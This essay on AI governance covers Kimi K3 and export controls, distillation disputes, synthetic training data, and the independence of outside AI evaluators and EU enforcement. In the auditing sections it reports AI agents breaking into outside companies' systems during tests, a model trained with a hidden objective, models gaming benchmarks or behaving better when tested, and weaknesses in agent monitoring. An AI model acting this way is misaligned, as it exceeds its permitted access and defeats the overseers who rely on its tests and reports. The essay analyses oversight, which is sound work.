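A condition that a government attaches to the best closed models therefore binds a determined user for about half a year. That may still be worthwhile, because defenders need the time to prepare that AISI says open models' lag gives them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

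### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came unusually close to the closed models. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 59, and the next-best open model 51. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

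K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in 41 tasks K3 never managed the most serious kind of exploit, which is running its own code on the target. The strongest models managed it in 20 of the tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, although it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying any of this. A model that trails by three points on a general index can evidently trail by much more on the abilities that worry governments most.

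K3 is also very large. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, but the hardware has to hold all 2.8 trillion in memory. That takes at least about 1,680 gigabytes, according to *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide for vLLM, a free program for running models. A server with eight Nvidia H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, so K3 needs two such servers. The cloud company Hyperstack got it working on 32 older H100s, which together cost $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving many users, according to Northflank.

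Open weights don't remove the need for chips. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* reports that Moonshot itself had to stop accepting new customers for a while after the launch because it was short of computing power. But one copy needs very few chips by the standards of export control. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres applies from about 750 H100s, and an H200 counts the same as an H100. At 16 H200s per copy, a Chinese company could run 46 copies of K3 on 736 rented chips and stay below the limit. Chip controls can restrict how many people use an open model, but they can hardly stop a particular group from using it.

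Rules based on training compute may have missed K3 too. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so K3 would have reached 10²⁶ operations after

10²⁶ / (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens. K3 is below that threshold unless the company trained it on about ten times as much data or used a lot of compute in later stages of training. K3 would pass the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations if it were trained on 16 trillion tokens.

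### A licence that gives regulators something to reach

K3's licence restores some of the leverage that publishing the weights gave up. Anyone may run the model for internal use, but a company that sells access to it and has revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. That requirement covers almost every cloud provider. Interconnected explains why the agreement matters in American law. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that downloading a free model might count as receiving information, which the government may have no power to forbid. But a contract with Moonshot is plainly a transaction, and the government can block transactions or impose sanctions on a company.

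Most users will probably go through a provider that needs such a contract. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants* cites analysts who expect few customers to run a model this large themselves. Willison found seven providers offering K3 on the routing service OpenRouter when the weights came out, mostly at Moonshot's own price. Sanctions could push American companies out of this business fairly quickly, but they wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded or providers in countries that didn't join in.

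Users of an open model also depend on its developer for the next version. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares Chinese open models to the telecoms equipment that Huawei sold to developing countries. The equipment was expensive, but Chinese state loans to buy it were very cheap, and the leverage came from customers having to return to the same supplier. The comparison seems right for countries that build public services around one family of models. Their dependence is weaker for now than it was in telecoms, because, as Sharma also notes, a ministry could retrain its system on an American model within months. Beijing could try to exploit this dependence, but its draft export rules of October 2026 offer simplified licensing for open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.

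### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Some Chinese developers have allegedly trained their own models by distilling American ones. In distillation, a developer writes many questions, sends them to a stronger model and collects the answers, ideally with the reasoning and the steps the model took. The developer throws out the bad answers and trains its own model to predict the rest, one token at a time. It can also use the stronger model to grade the work of the model it is training.

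Training a model on a stronger model's output can save a lot of effort. In its *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025), DeepSeek compared two copies of a 32-billion-parameter open model. It trained one by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and that copy solved 47 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition. It trained the other on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its much larger R1 model, and that copy solved 72.6 per cent. This kind of training happens during fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used in a model's initial training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

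Distillation reduces the compute a developer needs, but it doesn't make the developer self-sufficient, because someone else must first train the teacher model. It doesn't evade the chip controls, though it can violate the teacher model's terms of use. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

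On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, of distilling other companies' AI models on an industrial scale. MeriTalk reports that the six companies allegedly took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok from late 2024 onwards. The advisory also lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

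China has denied wrongdoing and defended the practice. Its embassy called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly described distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is standard, and developers everywhere use it on their own models, but the dispute is about taking answers from a competitor who forbids it.

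People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* takes the second view, citing the fact that researchers in China publish over 40 per cent of the world's AI papers. That share is evidence of talent, but talented laboratories may also rely on distillation.

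If each of the 16 million exchanges had 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. The Chinese companies must therefore have got most of their models' general knowledge elsewhere. But DeepSeek's experiment greatly improved a model's mathematics with only a twentieth as many examples, so distillation could account for much of the skill that developers add late in training.

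Distillation can't account for everything in K3. Moonshot says that changes to the model's design and training got about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute as its predecessor did, and nobody can copy a design from a chatbot's answers. Distillation better explains K3's weakness at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests the connection, and the likely reason is that closed models refuse many requests for exploits, so a copier would collect few good examples. But Moonshot may just have put less work into hacking.

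American model companies keep some leverage over the developers following them if those developers need American models' answers for training. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If American companies block most of the fraudulent accounts and Chinese models' lag behind American ones grows from six months to twelve, Kratsios was right. If the lag stays the same despite the blocking, Chinese developers mostly didn't need the answers or found other ways to get them.

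### The "efficiency shock"

In *The efficiency shock in AI governance*, Alexander (2026) makes the general case against relying on chokepoints. According to Ansari's summary of the argument, capable open models make this kind of governance partly obsolete because people no longer have to go through a few cloud providers to use AI.

Some users appear to have switched to Chinese open models. According to Lawfare, these models accounted for under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its customers are probably much quicker to change models than most.

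The word "partly" matters in Alexander's claim. Regulators can no longer count on a handful of companies to see or stop harmful uses of a good open model, since anyone with two servers can run K3 privately. But offering K3 to millions of people still takes thousands of chips, and training its successor takes more. The argument is strongest for small-scale misuse and weakest for frontier training, where Moonshot faces the same chip shortage as everyone else in China.

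It could become stronger if the hardware requirement falls. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year or less. If that pattern held for K3, a comparable model would run on a gaming computer by about the middle of 2027. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. It warns that governing through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a model on one card is a much more distant prospect than running a finished one.

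Writers who accept most of this still disagree about what to do. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that developers will get around any single point of control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) instead argues that governments should focus on hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running, because restricting the models only moves their use to where governments can't see it. Such chips could help with large clusters. But to catch someone running one copy of K3, the scheme would have to cover nearly every AI server in the world, including those companies have already bought.

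### Can developers generate their own training data?

Developers still pay people a great deal for data. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI, which hires people to write and grade examples, had taken in more than $1 billion the year before, and its competitor Scale AI $870 million. At K3's list price of $15 per million tokens, $1 billion would buy about 67 trillion tokens of generated text, more than four times as much as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. Since the developers chose to pay people, human data must have offered something they couldn't get by generating more text.

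Generated text lacks new information, and repeatedly training models on it can damage them. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text from the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Each model had missed some rarer material and added mistakes, and the next model learned from its output. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in every round.

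Developers don't have to throw away their old data, and this turns out to matter a lot. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out what happens in linear regression, a very simple kind of model. If each generation replaces the data, the error after *n* generations is *n* times what it was after the first. If each generation adds to the data, the error is multiplied by only

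1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds about 1.64. After ten generations the error is 10 times the original in one case and 1.55 times in the other. The researchers saw the same pattern in small language models. Collapse is therefore a real danger for a careless developer, but a poor reason to think that generated data can't work.

Generated data works best where a computer can check the answers. A model can attempt a mathematics problem a hundred times, and the developer then trains it on the correct attempts. The checking adds information that the model didn't have. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, with no human-written solutions at that stage, and raised its score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Developers can also train models on programs that pass their tests and proofs that a computer can verify.

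AI can also replace some human judgment on tasks with no definite answer. Lee and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained one model to write summaries using people's preferences and another using an AI model's preferences. Human judges liked the two models' summaries equally, and the researchers estimated that the AI's ratings cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. But summaries are fairly easy to judge. In medicine or law, somebody has to know what a good answer looks like before an AI can grade one, and companies such as Mercor now sell the time of people with that knowledge.

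Data suppliers have hardly ever served as a lever on AI developers, however. No government seems to have told a labelling company to impose safety conditions on its customers. Such a requirement would be hard to enforce, since customers can change suppliers quickly. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale AI in 2025, but reportedly began moving the work to competitors within days of Meta buying 49 per cent of the company that June.

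The closest thing to a control on data suppliers is a 2025 American rule that restricts sales of Americans' sensitive personal data, such as health and location records, to China and a few other countries. The rule protects the people the data describes, and a developer of language models could do without such records. Copyright has cost developers more. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. But courts can enforce copyright directly against a developer, whether or not it buys any data. Generated data may therefore reduce data suppliers' sales without weakening regulators much.

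### Rewriting half a million lines of code

Most of the software that AI developers use is free, so suppliers have a strong hold only in a few areas, such as chip design tools. AI can now write programs as large as many commercial products. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published in July 2026, describes how Jarred Sumner supervised Claude as it translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from another programming language into Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days.

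GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) by Engineer's Codex. One engineer did most of the work, with some help from a team. The AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. The engineer thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. If that team had eight people, each costing $250,000 a year, and needed 18 months, the job would have cost $3 million. At the same rate, the AI and three and a half months of one engineer's time cost about $193,000. That is roughly one-fifteenth as much, though the saving is somewhat smaller after counting the colleagues who helped.

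Both projects had an advantage that someone replacing a purchased product would lack. The old program already defined what the new one should do, including thousands of small decisions recorded nowhere else. An agent could translate one part, run the tests, see which failed and try again, without asking anyone. Bun's tests are mostly JavaScript programs that Bun has to run correctly, so they work whatever language Bun itself is written in. Good tests also let many agents work at once, because each can quickly check whether it has broken something.

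A company that wants to stop buying a commercial program has neither its code nor its tests. It can run the program and compare the results with its own version, but the licence may forbid that, and the company will find only the differences it thinks to look for. Even a working replacement may fall short, as Normal Computing's AI-written chip simulator does on speed. AI helps much more when a free program with public code and tests already exists and only needs adapting, but in those cases companies already depended less on the commercial supplier.

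A developer that writes its software with a rented model still depends on the model's owner, but open weights can remove that dependence too. In Moonshot's own results, K3 did about as well as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on most coding tests, so a developer that lost access to American models could still do much of this work on two of its own servers.

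## Does AI make outside auditors unnecessary?

Developers care mainly about the quality of the software or data they buy, so a version made in-house can be just as good. But people trust an outside evaluation partly because the developer didn't produce it. Outside evaluators provide labour and tools, specialist knowledge, and independence. AI can already do much of the labour and some of the specialist work, but a developer's tests of its own systems still aren't independent. Better in-house testing therefore threatens outside auditors mainly where nobody requires developers to use them.

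### How much of an audit AI can do

Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates much of the work of testing how a model behaves. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as an assistant discovering fraud at the company it works for. One AI model then plays the users and simulates the tools, and another grades the transcript for deception, flattery and other faults. Anthropic first tried 111 situations on each of 14 models, or 1,554 combinations, which is more conversations than most teams would write and grade by hand.

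AI helps even more with reading old transcripts. During some security tests that should have had no internet access, Claude models broke into real companies' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the search for similar cases. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes per transcript, that review would have taken more than 400 people working for a year. The search found four break-ins, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and nothing else as serious.

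An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four break-ins. It relied on AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and then found the fourth break-in, which dated from January. METR's labour and expertise mattered little here; it helped mainly because a company that has to hand over its records has a reason to check that they are complete.

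It is less clear how well AI does at the investigative part of an audit. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams of researchers to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Later that year, Anthropic gave AI agents a similar task. A single agent succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised that to 42 per cent. Today's models would probably do much better. Four teams are too few to prove much, but their results suggest that access to a model's internal workings and training data can matter more than who or what investigates it.

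Specialist knowledge is hard to automate partly because specialists don't yet agree on what a good test is. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark only because its training taught it to game the benchmark, and running the benchmark more times won't reveal this. Human experts also still find problems that a developer and its AI have missed. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

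The same tools make outside auditors cheaper and more capable. Anyone can download Petri, and METR (2026) has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations on a massive scale, for others to use, including at least one government unit. In the make-or-buy model, AI lowers the price of buying an audit as well as the cost of doing one in-house. Outside auditors may gain more than developers do, because they are more short-staffed.

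### Why a company can't supply its own independence

A simple calculation shows how little in-house skill can do for a company that people don't trust. Suppose one model in five has a serious fault, and the developer's own team detects 90 per cent of faults without ever raising a false alarm. If the developer always publishes what the team finds, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 20 per cent to 2.4 per cent:

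(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024

If readers think the developer would hide half of the faults its team found, they should still see a 12 per cent chance of a fault after a clean report. Even if AI made the in-house test perfect, that chance would fall only to 11 per cent. An outside auditor that detected just 70 per cent of faults but always reported them would lower it to 7 per cent.

Readers can't tell an honest developer from a dishonest one, so an honest developer has something to gain from an outside audit even when no law requires one. Using more AI in-house doesn't help readers tell the difference. For example, Anthropic had Claude review the misalignment assessment in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. Claude may have made good criticisms, but it is Anthropic's product, and the assessment is about Claude's conduct.

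Financial audit is the obvious comparison. Since the 1930s, American law has required listed companies to have an independent accountant certify their accounts, even though large companies employ many skilled accountants of their own. Better accounting software has not removed that duty, because investors want someone other than management to check the figures.

Keeping auditors independent took more than a law requiring companies to hire them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and set up a board to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay their auditors, but a listed company that changes its auditor must publicly disclose the change and any recent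 disagreements between them, so it can't quietly dismiss an auditor for being difficult.

AI evaluators have few of these protections. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties this close would probably have to withdraw from an audit. That seems a fair criticism, but not a reason to ignore METR's findings, several of which have been unwelcome to Anthropic. The objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will is harder to answer.

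### Money and models from the companies under audit

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it uses free access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports since 2023, and the developer took part in 12 of them. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. Both publish their models' weights, so an evaluator can study the models without permission. An evaluator that offends the developer of a closed model may lose the access that makes its work useful.

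Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside Anthropic, even though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Accenture's position resembles Arthur Andersen's at Enron, though Anthropic has at least been open about the arrangement.

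Evaluators rely on developers' technology too. If METR uses Claude to read Anthropic's transcripts, it may miss whatever Claude tends to overlook, and Claude may rate another copy of itself too highly. An evaluator can use a competitor's model instead, but the developer would presumably hesitate to let it read internal records. An open-weight model on the evaluator's own computers would avoid both problems, but it would be about half a year behind the best closed models.

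### What METR learned from private information

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outside auditor can add. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it weak. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but other evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it that the risk was very low.

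Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the next report on METR's behalf. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

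The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could have questioned its argument, but they could not have discovered this. The reviewers saw only this document, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions.

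METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public risk report, Anthropic had said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was as consistent with a factor of 1.2 as with 1.97.

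METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This outside judgment matters because a company that sets its own thresholds usually also decides whether it has crossed them.

The public still can't check most of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. When a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December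 to provide the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement, but a smaller one than being able to see the evidence.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made a similar promise. The two companies have since made different arrangements.

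Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

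OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. Three of them will assess specific safety questions, and the table compares their main terms with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Who decides on access | Who can redact or delay | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, which has promised "employee-like" access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | Anthropic has promised ongoing access, but no law obliges it to continue |
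| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays | After four months |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI chose one large training run, and METR sets priorities within it | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, request by request | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | After six weeks, with a larger assessment planned for early 2027 |

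Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the publication terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

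NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Auditors often learn what to look for by talking to staff, and an employee with a serious complaint might reasonably decide not to make contact under this rule. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

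Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and it provides computing power but does not pay Transluce. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce can therefore take complaints to people other than the managers whose work it is assessing, but the committee is still part of OpenAI.

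Goodfire, the fourth organisation, is a company that studies the internal workings of models. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and will publish some of its findings, though they are primarily for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work is useful, but it provides labour and expertise rather than independence, and AI could probably replace it more easily than other kinds of evaluation.

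Anthropic's arrangement is clearly closer to what both chief executives promised. Even so, nobody outside either company can demand entry, whereas a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. The evaluators' best protection is probably their right to describe the limits on their work. If Anthropic ended METR's access after a critical report, or OpenAI refused most of Transluce's requests, the public would at least find out.

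### Models that only employees can use

For a long time, outside evaluators mostly saw a model shortly before release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while only the company is using the model. For example, a misaligned model might sabotage the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the finished model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual.

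In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Apollo notes that the problem arose long before the final version of the model, which is the one outsiders usually test. Anthropic's most capable model that month, which it calls Model 2, was also for internal use only. If a company uses a model internally for six months and lets auditors in only for the last two weeks, the auditors can't prevent anything that goes wrong in the first five and a half months.

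Outsiders have had some access to internal models. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Transluce will also study at least one internal OpenAI model, but it is barred from publishing those results, so only OpenAI and its board will see them.

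AI makes this gap more important because a developer whose models speed up its own research has a reason to keep using the best one privately, even if it never sells it. Rules that apply when a model reaches the market would then not cover the period when the developer used the model most.

### What the law requires

At least as first passed, no law in the European Union, California or New York unconditionally requires every frontier developer to hire an outside auditor.

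The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but allows the testing to be done in-house. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, agree to use independent outside evaluators as well, unless a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. The European Commission can also evaluate models itself. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

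California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering their use of outside assessors and to disclose, before each release of a frontier model, how much those assessors were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. The law also covers internal use, requiring developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had used less. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

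New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar disclosure duties and a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents. It doesn't require an outside audit either.

Anthropic has also circulated a bill in Congress, and Politico published the text in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Without licences, regulators couldn't disqualify a careless evaluator the way they can a careless accountant, and a developer could look for the most lenient evaluator. A damning assessment also wouldn't stop a release by itself.

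### Whether better in-house testing weakens audits

If a law did require an outside audit, a developer would still need one however good its own testing team was, just as a listed company must have its accounts audited however good its accounts department is. Where audits are voluntary, a developer could stop having them. OpenAI, for example, might let its agreements with outside testers lapse in 2027 and argue, perhaps correctly, that its own AI had tested its models more thoroughly than they could. Customers and insurers might accept that argument.

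Both companies let more outsiders in during 2026, even as their in-house tools were improving quickly. Both had come under public pressure and had just had embarrassing security incidents. Anthropic, at least, has also signed an accord with the White House that commits it to working with outside evaluators. These pressures probably explain the change better than any shortage of labour or skill, which fits the view that developers want auditors mainly for their independence. It also means evaluators could lose their access once the pressure fades.

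AI could weaken even a compulsory audit if developers' understanding of their systems improved much faster than the auditors' did. An auditor with last year's tools might approve work it didn't properly understand. A legislature could reduce this risk by giving auditors the right to use the developer's strongest internal models and to talk to its employees without the developer's permission.

An auditor's access matters as much as the legal duty to be audited. No law required METR's October review, yet it revealed something about Anthropic's monitoring that the public report had not. A compulsory audit would have missed this if the developer could withhold the internal report from the auditor. Legislators who want audits to give them leverage would therefore have to decide who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can see and who can dismiss the auditor. Under the current agreements, developers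 largely decide all three.

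## What leverage is left when suppliers lose their hold?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to investigate companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union. It doesn't need their permission, unlike the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who are there because the companies let them in. A developer can't avoid this oversight by making its own chips or software, because the duties apply to the model and the company behind it.

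### Regulating the developer directly

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets the Commission's evaluators demand source code, the model's weights and access to the computers that run it, up to everything an employee can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that it doesn't see what the evaluators are trying. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm and initial evidence of a breach, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case.

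The fine is probably a smaller threat than losing the EU market. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin, gives the maximum as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a large company, 3 per cent is about eleven days' revenue. Suppose a developer has $50 billion of annual revenue and earns a fifth of it in the EU. The maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, but losing the EU market would cost it $10 billion of revenue every year. The value of that market also limits what the Commission can ask for, because a developer would do better to leave the EU if complying cost more than its profits there.

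The European Commission has started cautiously. Its preferred first tool is talking with developers about compliance, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission). *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reported the first formal requests for information in early September, to developers the Commission did not name. By October OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests too, after their agents hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both had already supplied documents voluntarily, which the EU's AI Office judged insufficient. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes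 loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal cases could open in December or January.

These cases may settle how early in a model's life the powers apply. The hacks happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts research. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says the power to evaluate covers models before release, but some lawyers think the exemption puts such testing out of reach. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Ansari also cites a scholarly argument that the Act covers AI systems a company uses internally, with only narrow exceptions. If the lawyers are right, a developer could use its strongest model privately for months before the Commission could do much about it.

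Staffing is a more ordinary problem. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but when it judges their independence it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous twelve months. The rule is sensible, but it could make it harder to appoint the people who know most about testing frontier models, since they tend to have worked with the companies that make them.

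### Moving controls up the supply chain

A government that has no authority over a developer can try to act through the company that makes its chips. Designing chips in-house makes little difference, because OpenAI and Google send their designs to a foundry, as Nvidia does.

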